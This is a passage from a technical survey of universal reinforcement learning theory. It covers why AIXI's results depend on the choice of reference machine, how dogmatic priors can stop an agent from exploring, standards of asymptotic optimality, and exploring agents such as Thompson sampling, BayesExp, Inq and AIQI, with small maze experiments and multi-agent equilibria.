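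The natural probability of a computer would be the share of time that the walk spends there in the long run. These shares $q(U)$ would have to form a stationary distribution, which means that one more round of imitation leaves them unchanged:

$$q(U)=\sum_{V}q(V)\,P_V(U),$$

where $P_V(U)$ is the probability that the walk moves from $V$ to $U$. One could then average the Solomonoff probabilities of all computers with the weights $q(U)$, and no single machine would have a special role.

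Müller proved that no such distribution exists on the set of all universal computers, because the walk can wander off and never return. A simple version of his construction uses a series of computers $M_1,M_2,M_3,\dots$ The computer $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary reference computer, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. Each $M_i$ is universal because it can always reach the reference computer. But the chance that a walk starting at $M_1$ stays in the series forever is

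$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\tfrac{15}{16}\times\dots\approx0.29.$$

The walk can reach $M_1$ from any universal computer, so it visits each computer only finitely often. Every computer's long-run share is therefore 0, so the shares can't add up to 1. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each member mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

He also gives a more general reason for the failure. Applying the same computable permutation of strings to every computer's output doesn't change which computers imitate which, or how easily. A stationary distribution would therefore have to give a computer and all its versions with permuted outputs the same probability. There are infinitely many of these versions, so their probabilities couldn't add up to 1.

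The swap amounts to renaming the objects that the strings describe. If two strings describe the safe world and the world with the shaft, a renaming can exchange them, and how easily computers can imitate one another gives no reason to prefer either naming. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity. A stationary distribution does exist for some smaller sets of computers, but renaming the outputs of every computer in such a set gives another set that works equally well, so one would still have to choose between the sets.

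### Seven bits of prejudice

One could instead fix a reference machine $U$ and accept another machine $U'$ only if each can imitate the other using a short program. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the lengths of these programs for the machines behind their bad priors. In the table, $m$ is the agent's lifetime, $\pi$ is the policy that the dogmatic prior enforces, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold: the agent never leaves $\pi$ while the value of $\pi$ is above $\varepsilon$.

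| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the good one | Extra bits to run the good machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | $K(U)+K(m)$ plus a constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)$ plus a constant | $-\log_2\varepsilon$, rounded up |

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine can start the good machine with a 7-bit prefix, which is shorter than the code a computer normally uses to store one letter. Of the 128 possible 7-bit prefixes, one starts the good machine and the other 127 start the environment that punishes any departure from $\pi$. The good machine's worlds therefore share 1/128 of the total weight. That share stays the same while the agent follows $\pi$, so departing is worth at most 1/128, or about 0.008.

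A limit on the number of extra bits would help against the indifference prior. That prior needs 1,000 extra bits for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, so a limit of 100 would exclude it. The same limit would exclude the dogmatic prior only if $\varepsilon$ were below $2^{-100}$, and a designer doesn't need a value that small.

The length of the program that the good machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one doesn't help much either. That program must describe the good machine itself, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, and the last two descriptions are short if $\pi$ is "always go left" and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. A harmful prejudice can be very simple, unlike $U_{\text{bad}}$, which was easy to recognise because it contained a million random bits.

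Even a limit of one bit would not prevent the failure. Suppose programs that begin with 1 run on the good machine and programs that begin with 0 run the punishing environment. Suppose also that following $\pi$ is worth 0.5 and that ordinary AIXI would expect 0.9 from departing. The agent with the new prior expects half as much from departing, 0.45, so it keeps following $\pi$.

The limit also depends on the choice of $U$. If another designer started from the dogmatic machine, that machine would need no translation, and the ordinary machine would need justification instead. A limit in both directions ensures that two machines are close, but doesn't determine which has the better prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that such limits only push the choice back to the reference machine.

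They also mention symmetric priors, which Shane Legg and Joel Veness used for measuring intelligence. Such a prior gives an environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward $r$ becomes $1-r$. This seems to rule out the dogmatic prior, since an environment that gives reward 0 forever after disobedience would have the same weight as one that gives reward 1 forever after it.

But a prior can be both symmetric and dogmatic. One can be built by adding to a symmetric mixture an environment that behaves like the mixture as long as the agent follows $\pi$. Once the agent departs from $\pi$, it receives reward 0 forever if its first reward was below 1/2, and reward 1 forever if it was above 1/2. (If the first reward was exactly 1/2, a coin toss decides.) Inverting all the rewards leaves this environment unchanged, so it can be given 99% of the weight without breaking the symmetry.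 An agent whose first reward was below 1/2 will then follow $\pi$ just as it would under the original dogmatic prior.

### Averaging over machines, or agreeing on one

If no single universal machine is natural, one might average over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies this idea for sequence prediction, using a hyperprior (a probability distribution over priors) to average the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines. Young proves that this averaging can produce every Solomonoff prior and no others.

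The proof shows why averaging can't remove a prejudice. Let $\xi$ be any universal mixture, and let $c$ be any average over all universal machines. Since $\xi$ contains everything of this kind, it contains $c$ with some positive weight. Take away a part $\delta$ of that weight and rescale what remains to get another universal mixture $\xi'$. Then

$$\xi=(1-\delta)\,\xi'+\delta\,c.$$

The right-hand side is an average over all universal machines, with most of the weight on the machine for $\xi'$. If $\xi$ gives $c$ a weight of 0.02, one can choose $\delta=0.01$, which puts 99% of the weight on $\xi'$. So any prior, however strange, is an average over all machines with suitable weights, and the designer has to justify those weights. Young's theorem concerns predictors that take no actions, but the proof only uses mixtures of distributions, so the same argument presumably works for AIXI's environments.

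Data can make up for a poor hyperprior in prediction. Young shows that the total excess error over a set of sequences is bounded by an amount that depends on how complex their source is under the hyperprior, so the average excess error per sequence shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. More data from the left corridor doesn't help the robot in the same way, because none of it comes from the right corridor.

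*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes instead that everyone adopt one simple machine as a Schelling point, a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. People could still write programs in their own languages and translate them for the common machine. This would keep the constants in the theory's bounds small, so the specific choice of machine would matter little. That is reasonable for a predictor's error bounds. But agreement alone wouldn't make a machine safe for AIXI, because a difference of a few bits can decide whether the agent ever tries the right corridor.

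Participants in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* ran into the same difficulty. One granted that there is a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors, since an agent with a ridiculous prior would take ridiculously long to learn. Another asked how to define a good prior, beyond its being universal, and suggested that there may be no correct prior but still a right one for a particular person. On that view, a prior expresses a person's judgement about which worlds matter, and no theorem about machines could supply that judgement.

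### Where Bayes-optimal agents do succeed

A designer who knows more about the environment can use a smaller class of environments, which can sometimes solve the problem. Hutter applied his self-optimising theorem to finite Markov decision processes that are ergodic, meaning that the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the effective horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy for this class is strongly asymptotically optimal, whatever positive weights the prior gives to the members of the class.

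Ergodicity lets the agent explore everything again after any history, and the growing horizon shrinks the share of future value it could lose by doing so. Suppose a full exploration takes 1,000 steps and the agent uses the weights $1/(k(k+1))$. Those steps carry half of the remaining weight if the exploration starts at step 1,000, but only 1% if it starts at step 99,000. With $\gamma=0.9$, they carry practically all of it at any time, so the potential loss never becomes small.

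Leike points out that with a bounded horizon, something like a dogmatic prior can trap the agent's beliefs even in this class. A permanent hell isn't ergodic, but a very long stay in a bad place is. Suppose the feared shaft has a way out, which the robot finds with probability 0.001 on each day, after which it can return to the left corridor. With $\gamma=0.9$, falling in is worth

$$0.5\times\frac{0.9\times0.001}{1-0.9\times0.999}\approx0.0045,$$

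hardly better than falling in forever. If the robot gives the shaft a probability of 0.9 and gives 0.1 to a right corridor that always yields 1, going right is worth about 0.104, and it stays left. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the fall is worth about 0.455 and going right about 0.509, so the robot goes. However long the bad stay is, a growing horizon eventually makes it look short.

The theorem requires only that some sequence of policies approaches the best value in every environment of the class on the agent's own history. This condition can also hold for reasons other than ergodicity. In the earlier example of the draught, a robot that always goes left gradually learns which world it is in, so a policy that acts on this evidence can do well in both worlds.

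Without the draught, the condition fails even for a class of two worlds. If the agent has only turned left so far, a policy that goes right loses 0.5 in the world with the permanent shaft, and a policy that stays left loses 0.5 in the safe world, so no policy does well in both. AIXI's class contains many such pairs of worlds.

The guarantee for a smaller class holds only if the true environment belongs to it. A designer who restricts the class to ergodic processes gives every permanent trap a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. A robot with such a prior and a growing horizon will eventually try the right corridor, even if the shaft is real and has no way out.

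## Which agents explore enough, and in what sense?

Orseau's theorem shows that no Bayes-optimal agent with a universal prior does well in all computable environments. An agent that does well in all of them must therefore sometimes act against its own estimate of what will earn the most reward. Several designs do this, but they differ in what makes them explore and in how completely they stop making mistakes.

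### Three standards

Write $\Delta_t=V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ for the shortfall of a policy $\pi$ at step $t$. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class $\mathcal{M}$ if its shortfall disappears in every environment $\mu$ of the class, on the histories that the policy itself produces. This can happen in three ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{strongly:}\quad & \Delta_t\to 0 \ \text{ with probability 1},\\
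\text{weakly:}\quad & \tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta_t\to 0 \ \text{ with probability 1},\\
\text{in mean:}\quad & \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\Delta_t]\to 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Lattimore and Hutter defined the strong and weak versions of asymptotic optimality. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) used optimality in mean in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Since the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, a policy is optimal in mean exactly when the probability of a shortfall above any fixed size shrinks to zero. A strongly optimal policy is also weakly optimal and optimal in mean.

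The weaker standards both allow infinitely many bad mistakes. Leike and colleagues consider an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ and two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. The agent uses the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These mistakes become rarer over time, with only 20 in the first million steps, so the agent's average shortfall goes to zero and it is weakly optimal. But its shortfall is at least 0.1 at each of these steps, so it is not strongly optimal. It is not optimal in mean either, because it makes these mistakes with certainty.

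A player can also be optimal in mean without being weakly optimal. Suppose it divides time into blocks, each as long as all the earlier ones together, and independently uses the bad machine throughout the $n$th block with probability $1/n$. The chance of a shortfall at step $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. Yet with probability 1 the player uses the bad machine in infinitely many blocks, and at the end of each of these the average shortfall over all steps so far is about 1/2 or more.

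### What no deterministic agent can do

Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that these standards are hard to meet. They considered the class of all deterministic computable environments, a computable discount function, and policies that pick a single action after each history. Their theorem has three parts:

1. No such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy of this kind is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
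3. With the weights $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$, no policy of this kind is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not.

The proof of the first part uses an environment $\mu$ with two actions. "Up" always gives reward 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, so the best policy always goes up and has value 1/2. A run of consecutive downs is long if it covers more than a quarter of the discount weight that remained when it began. With $\gamma=0.9$, three steps are enough. A policy about to make a long run has a value of at most $\tfrac34\times\tfrac12=\tfrac38$. If $\pi$ is strongly optimal, its value in $\mu$ must approach 1/2, so it can make only finitely many long runs, and none after some step $T$.

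Let $\nu$ be an environment that is identical to $\mu$ until step $T$. From then on, the down that completes a long run of downs gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. Since $\pi$ makes no long run after step $T$, it receives the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, and its value there is at most 1/2. A policy that always goes down gets no reward until it completes a long run, then 1 at every step. The steps without reward carry at most a quarter of the weight, so this policy has a value of at least 3/4. The shortfall of $\pi$ in $\nu$ is therefore always at least 1/4. With $\gamma=0.9$, always going down has a value of 0.81, and the shortfall is at least 0.31.

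This argument resembles Orseau's proof but does not use the agent's beliefs, so it covers every deterministic agent, Bayesian or not. As *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) restates the result, no deterministic policy can guarantee a long-run shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ in this class if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4.

The second part has little to do with exploration. Given a computable policy, one can write an environment that runs the policy and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one it picks. The policy gets 0 forever, while the best value is 1. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this environment is about as complex as the policy. They don't expect the world to be adversarial in this way, except possibly when the environment is itself a learning agent.

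For the third part, going down gives a reward of 1/4, and the run that unlocks the larger reward must last from some step $t$ to step $2t$. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, such a run covers about half of the remaining weight however late it starts. Infinitely many such runs would repeatedly pull the average value at least 1/64 below 1/2, so a weakly optimal policy must eventually stop making them. It then misses the unlocked reward, and its value is at most 1/2, while always going down would have a value of at least 5/8.

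When the agent can always recover, a growing horizon makes the reward lost to exploration small relative to the horizon. It doesn't help in Lattimore and Hutter's environment, because the necessary exploration grows along with the horizon.

### Agents that meet a standard

All the agents in this table explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. Their guarantees hold only if the true environment is among those the agent considers.

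| Agent | What makes it explore | Environments | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | A hypothesis that promises more reward | Finite classes | Strong |
| Burst explorer | Coin flips, at a falling rate | All deterministic computable ones | Weak, with geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | Expected information above a falling threshold | Countable classes, including chance | Weak, if the horizon grows more slowly than time |
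| Thompson sampling | Acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis | Countable classes, including chance | In mean |
| Inq | Coin flips weighted by expected information | All computable ones, including chance | Strong, with a bounded horizon |
| AIQI | Random actions at a fixed rate | Those in which it can predict its own returns | Strong, up to a margin $\varepsilon$ |

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, use the most favourable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. In the deterministic case, the agent picks the environment with the highest achievable value among those that still fit its history, and follows the best policy for that environment until a percept contradicts it. The agent never uses the prior weights, so a pessimistic prior can't keep it from exploring. The robot at the two corridors would go right on the first day because it could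 achieve a value of 1 in the safe world.

This works because the true environment always stays on the list, so the predicted value is never below the best value the agent can attain. If no percept ever contradicts the chosen environment, the agent receives the predicted value and is therefore optimal. If a percept does contradict it, the agent removes it from the list. With ten environments, this can happen at most nine times. A stuck Bayesian agent's lasting error is always an underestimate of the better policy. Optimism turns such errors into overestimates, which experience corrects.

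Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to compact classes, which are infinite classes that finitely many environments can approximate to any desired accuracy. It does not extend to the class of all computable environments. The optimist fails, for example, when the true environment is $\mu$ from the impossibility proof and the class also contains a version of $\nu$ for every possible starting time $T$. After every failed run of downs, some version of $\nu$ remains in which the reward becomes available a little later, so the optimist immediately tries again. It therefore plays down forever and earns nothing.

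Lattimore and Hutter's own agent can handle this class. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts as if the first one consistent with its history were true. At step $n$, it also has a $1/n$ chance of starting a burst of about $\log n$ random actions. With natural logarithms, it spends on average only about 95 of its first million steps exploring, and the fraction of time it spends exploring shrinks toward zero. But the bursts continue forever and eventually become longer than any fixed horizon.

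If the agent's current hypothesis keeps leaving it with a noticeable shortfall, infinitely many bursts will begin at moments when the shortfall is present. In each burst, the coin flips have some chance of matching the best policy for a whole horizon, which would refute the hypothesis. With two actions and a horizon of 44 steps, that chance is about 1 in 18 trillion. The chance doesn't shrink, so the refutation comes eventually, but the example shows that an asymptotic guarantee implies little about speed.

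### Exploring for information

An agent can explore far more efficiently if it chooses the actions that will teach it the most. Suppose that a history $h$ continues with new actions and percepts $h'$. The information gained is

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid hh')\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)},$$

which is large when the posterior weights have changed a lot. The robot gives probability 0.9 to the shaft and 0.1 to the safe corridor. Finding the corridor safe would give it $\log_2(1/0.1)\approx3.32$ bits, and finding the shaft would give it $\log_2(1/0.9)\approx0.15$ bits. The expected gain from going right is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits, while going left gains nothing.

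Orseau proposed knowledge-seeking agents, which maximise information instead of reward. The two main kinds are the entropy-seeking agent, which seeks percepts to which its mixture gave a low probability, and the information-seeking agent, which maximises the expected gain defined above. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent. If a screen shows one of 16 equally likely random patterns each day, each pattern gives the agent 4 bits of surprise, so it would watch the screen forever and ignore the corridor. The information-seeking agent gains nothing from the screen once it knows the odds of the patterns.

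The same paper describes both kinds of agent as strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments. This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because the theorem concerns reward, while the knowledge-seekers' value is the information they gain. In the environment with up and down, they can repeat the long run whenever they might learn something from it, since a day without reward does not reduce their value.

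BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, combines this behaviour with ordinary reward-seeking. At each decision, it computes how much information the best exploring policy is expected to gain and compares this with a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls towards zero. If the expected gain exceeds the threshold, it follows the exploring policy for a full effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. With $\varepsilon_t=1/t$ and information measured in bits without discounting, the robot would enter the right corridor on the third day, when the threshold drops to 0.33.

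This overcomes the prior's bias because a threat of punishment lowers the reward an agent expects from an action, but not the information it expects to gain. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI avoids deviating from its policy because it is 99% sure that doing so leads to hell. BayesExp still expects to learn something by deviating, and it does so once its exploration threshold falls below the information it expects to gain.

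Exploration also becomes rarer, because there is only a limited amount to learn. If the prior's entropy (its total uncertainty) is 10 bits, the agent can make at most 100 explorations, on average under its own mixture, that are each expected to yield more than 0.1 bits. Leike and colleagues note that BayesExp explores the class so completely that it learns to predict the results of even the policies it doesn't follow. Its guarantee is only weak, because each time it explores, it commits to doing so for a whole horizon, and its value drops at the start of that period.

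### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a different method for bandits in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts as if it were the true one. Leike and colleagues adapted this to general environments:

1. Draw an environment $\rho$ from the posterior.
2. Follow the best policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, where $\varepsilon_t$ falls towards zero.
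3. Repeat.

The robot draws the safe world with probability 0.1. If each period lasts 44 steps, it goes left for 396 steps on average before it first tries the right corridor. Going left never changes the robot's beliefs, so its chance of drawing the safe world stays at 0.1 each period, and it is certain to go right eventually. A dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$ only makes the wait longer, since about one draw in a hundred still gives a hypothesis without the punishment.

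The agent acts on each hypothesis for a whole horizon because a better policy may yield no reward for many steps. If it drew a new environment at every step, it would often abandon a plan halfway.

Leike explains the method by sorting the hypotheses into three groups. Some have a best policy that also does well in the true environment, so drawing one of them does no harm. Others predict more reward than the true environment can provide. When the agent draws one of these and follows its policy, it earns less than predicted and the hypothesis loses weight. The remaining hypotheses predict too little reward, and they lose weight when the agent follows a good policy and earns more than they predicted.

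The proof builds on the fact that a Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own policy. Any hypothesis $\rho$ that keeps a positive weight has a lasting chance of being drawn, and so does the true environment $\mu$. The best policies for both are therefore part of the agent's own behaviour, and the surviving hypotheses must come to agree about their results. For a typical draw $\rho$ this gives

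$$V^*_\mu=V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho\le V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho\approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu .$$

The policy the agent follows after drawing $\rho$ is thus almost as good in the true environment as the best policy. Leike and colleagues conclude that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment. The result requires no limit on the horizon, so it holds even with the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, for which no deterministic policy is weakly optimal.

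Another of their examples shows that Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. An agent earns a reward of 1/2 per step at home. It can also walk one step out, and from there either turn back or go one step further to a door. In the true environment the door is always locked, but for every $k$ there is a hypothesis that it opens after step $k$ and leads to a higher reward. The agent can never refute all of these hypotheses, so it samples one or another of them infinitely often. Once it is one step out, turning back is worth 0.45 with $\gamma=0.9$, but the agent has committed to trying the door, which is worth at most 0.405. These excursions become less and less likely but never stop. Whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal was left open.

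Leike and colleagues also show that if an agent achieves optimality in mean and can recover from its mistakes, its average regret per step goes to zero. Regret here is the total undiscounted reward the agent loses compared with following the best policy from the first step. The theorem requires positive, decreasing discount weights and a horizon that grows more slowly than time. Geometric discounting meets these requirements, but its constant horizon makes the recovery condition much stricter, because the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery as time passes.

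A Thompson sampling agent can explore and still earn a high average reward under the prior. AIXI's mixture is one of the environments in the environment class, so a designer can give it a high prior weight, such as 99%. The agent then draws the mixture most of the time and acts like AIXI, while the other draws preserve the guarantee. With a large enough weight on the mixture, the agent's score on the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure can be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

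With other priors, Thompson sampling can do much worse than a Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.95, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and loses 5 over 100 steps. Leike and colleagues estimate that a Thompson sampler would try about half the other machines before finding the best one, and would lose about 50.

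### Inq and the impossibility theorem

It remained unknown until 2019 whether any policy could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, answered this with an agent called Inq, short for "inquisitive reinforcement learner". Inq considers expeditions, which are plans for gaining as much information as possible in $m$ steps, for every length $m$. At each step it takes the next action of an $m$-step expedition with probability

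$$\rho=\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information that the expedition was expected to gain when it started and $\eta$ is a constant. The same rule applies separately to each expedition that could have begun in the last $m-1$ steps. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term in the formula keeps all these probabilities from adding up to more than 1.

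For the robot, going right is a one-step expedition that gains about 0.33 nats of information. With $\eta=1$, Inq would go right with a probability of at least 0.33 on the first day. It follows longer expeditions much less often. Inq has to choose a three-step expedition afresh at every step, each time with a probability of at most 1/36, so it completes one in this way with a probability of at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because the value of an agent locked into long expeditions would drop sharply infinitely often.

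The proof first shows that $\rho$ goes to zero. Inq completes an $m$-step expedition with probability $\rho^m$ and gains at least $\rho/\eta$ of information from it on average, so each chance to start one adds at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$ to the total expected information gain. That total cannot exceed the prior's entropy, which is finite because the prior gives complex environments slightly less weight than Solomonoff's does. Since $\rho$ is proportional to the information available, there is eventually almost nothing left to learn from any expedition, so Inq accurately predicts the results of every course of action over any fixed number of steps. Its Bayes-optimal actions are therefore nearly optimal in the true environment, and it takes them almost all the time.

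This is compatible with the first part of Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. Their abstract states the result for all agents, but their definition of a policy allows only one action after each history, and Inq chooses at random. Adding randomness to their own example shows that this difference is enough to reconcile the two results. Suppose an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ plays down at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, independently each time, and up otherwise. If it ever unlocks the reward of 1, it plays down from then on.

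At step 1,000 this agent plays down with probability 0.1, and at step 1,000,000 with probability 0.01. If the reward can't be unlocked, the agent's shortfall is at most half the probability of playing down, so the shortfall goes to zero. The chance of three downs in a row is about $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite, so such runs occur infinitely often with probability 1, and the agent eventually unlocks the reward if it can be unlocked. The agent is therefore strongly optimal in $\mu$ and in every version of $\nu$.

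A deterministic agent can't copy this, even by following a fixed list of random-looking digits. When the next three actions on the list are down, the agent is certain to take them, so its value drops by a fixed amount. The random agent is never certain to continue a run of downs, so it spreads the loss in value from exploring over many steps at which it might have explored but didn't.

A bounded horizon alone would not exempt Inq from Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, whose first part covers geometric discounting, where the horizon is bounded. Cohen and colleagues need the assumption for their proof because accurate predictions over any fixed number of steps may not be enough if the horizon grows faster than the agent learns. In the example with up and down, with the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, a long run at step 300 takes about 100 downs. Even an agent that played down half the time would complete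 one with a probability of only about $2^{-100}$. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

Cohen and colleagues report that a simple modification extends the second part of the theorem to random policies. For example, an environment can reward the action that a computable policy is less likely to take. So Inq is not computable either, though it would be for a finite class of environments.

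### Exploring at a fixed rate

AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduced in 2026, predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action, instead of reasoning about environments. It normally takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it takes a random one. Kim and Lee prove that for any margin $\varepsilon$, AIQI can be set up so that its shortfall eventually stays below $\varepsilon$.

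The fixed rate serves the same purpose as Inq's expeditions. Every sequence of actions keeps a constant chance of occurring, so AIQI's predictions about its own behaviour cover all actions. With $\tau=0.01$ and two actions, random choices alone would produce three downs in a row about once in 8 million attempts. The exploration never stops, so AIQI can't reach the optimal value exactly, but the loss is small if $\tau$ is small. With $\tau=0.001$, the chance of at least one random choice within 44 steps is about 4%.

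The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's prior must give positive weight to the true distribution of its returns. This requirement is circular because those returns depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, which reflective AIXI also uses.

Agents don't need such methods in small, regular classes of environments. Cohen and colleagues note that taking random actions at a small rate is enough in Markov decision processes. They need Inq for environments that keep producing new situations, such as conversations, where a chatbot never returns to an earlier state. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) lists information-based strategies among the only known methods for learning general environments.

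### Tests in small mazes

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran the first experiments that compared these agents. Most used a maze of 10 × 10 tiles with one hidden dispenser. An agent could move in four directions or stand still, and saw only whether there was a wall on each side. It lost 1 point for stepping on an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. On the dispenser it gained 100 points with probability 0.75. Each agent started with a uniform prior, used $\gamma=0.99$ and planned 6 steps ahead with 600 simulated futures per decision. The results are averages over 50 runs.

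The approximation of AIXI stopped exploring after about 150 steps with either of its two models. In one 20 × 20 maze with several dispensers, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found the better one. Aslanides and colleagues report that AIXI did significantly better with a model that treats each tile separately than with one that assumes a single dispenser. They explain that the more flexible model gives the agent more to learn, so the agent is less likely to get stuck, though it may also leave a dispenser it has found to look for a better one.

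An information-seeking agent with the flexible model had explored over 90% of its maze by step 440. It found the dispenser early but ignored it because its objective doesn't include reward.

Thompson sampling earned less than AIXI, and its results varied widely, although it has the better guarantee. When it drew a hypothesis about where the dispenser was, it walked to that tile and waited until the period ended. If the tile was more than 6 steps away, it was beyond the planning horizon, and the agent did nothing useful. The gap narrowed when both agents had a planning horizon of 10 steps and a limit of 100 milliseconds per action, because Thompson sampling only has to plan for one hypothesis at a time.

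Cohen and colleagues later tested Inq with the same settings. In 10 × 10 mazes it performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. In 20 × 20 mazes it matched BayesExp and outperformed Thompson sampling, probably because in a larger maze there are more hypotheses that place a dispenser out of the planner's reach. Kim and Lee have since run experiments with a computable approximation of AIQI.

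These early tests are weak evidence about the theorems. The planner looked only 6 steps ahead. With $\gamma=0.99$, those steps carry only about 6% of the total discount weight, and an effective horizon with $\varepsilon=0.01$ would be 459 steps. The short planning horizon therefore affected the results at least as much as the exploration rules did. A uniform prior also gives AIXI good reason to search the maze, whereas the theorems matter most when the prior discourages exploration.

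### When the environment contains other learners

When several agents share a world, each is part of the others' environment. One standard of success is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ this way. To learn to predict one another, the agents again need a grain of truth, meaning that each must give positive weight to the strategies the others use.

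*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses reflective oracles to construct a class of environments with this property. Bayes-optimal agents belong to the class and can consider one another possible, but they may still play suboptimally in an unknown environment. For example, suppose two robots each get a reward of 1 a day for going right and 0.5 for going left, whatever the other does. If each wrongly believes that the other would punish it forever for going right, both go left every day. They predict each other perfectly, but this is not an equilibrium because either could double its reward by going right.

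Agents that are asymptotically optimal in mean, such as Thompson samplers, converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium for every $\varepsilon>0$. The equilibrium requires each agent to play close to a best response to the others, and these agents eventually do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work to a class of strategies that covers every computable game. Bayesian players converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in repeated games whose rules they know, and Thompson samplers do so even when the game is unknown. The strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can approximate them ever more closely without giving a bound on the remaining error.

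An equilibrium need not be good for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Constant defection by both is a Nash equilibrium even when the game is repeated, so convergence to an equilibrium doesn't guarantee cooperation.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that can cooperate in one version of this game. These agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, so an agent facing an identical copy can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice. The agent expects the copy to cooperate if the agent itself does, and mutual cooperation gives a higher reward than mutual defection.

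With a grain of truth, these agents converge to what the paper calls an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs about a world that includes itself. Because the condition refers to beliefs, it can hold even when an agent is wrong about actions it never takes. The two robots that always go left are each responding optimally to their beliefs, so predicting their own actions would not be enough to get them into the right-hand corridor.

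## Is it a mistake to stop exploring?

A Bayes-optimal agent can stay stuck because it refuses a test that would have increased its reward. Agents such as Inq and BayesExp never permanently stop testing, but some tests destroy the agent that runs them. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, who designed Inq, prove that in a world where destruction remains possible, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

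### The theorem on curiosity

The theorem is about events, meaning anything that can happen in a history, such as the robot falling down the shaft. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognisable chances to cause it. More exactly, there must be a kind of situation that recurs forever and that a program can recognise from the history, along with a computable plan, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon>0$. Whenever the situation occurs, following the plan for $k$ steps must cause the event with probability above $\varepsilon$. If no such combination exists, the event has become inaccessible.

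For example, falling is accessible infinitely often if the floor of the right corridor gives way on 1% of visits and the robot stands at the fork every morning. Here the situation is standing at the fork, the plan is to go right, $k$ is 1, and $\varepsilon$ can be any number below 0.01.

The theorem also needs an assumption about the true environment, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the No Heaven Assumption. With probability 1,

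$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})<1.$$

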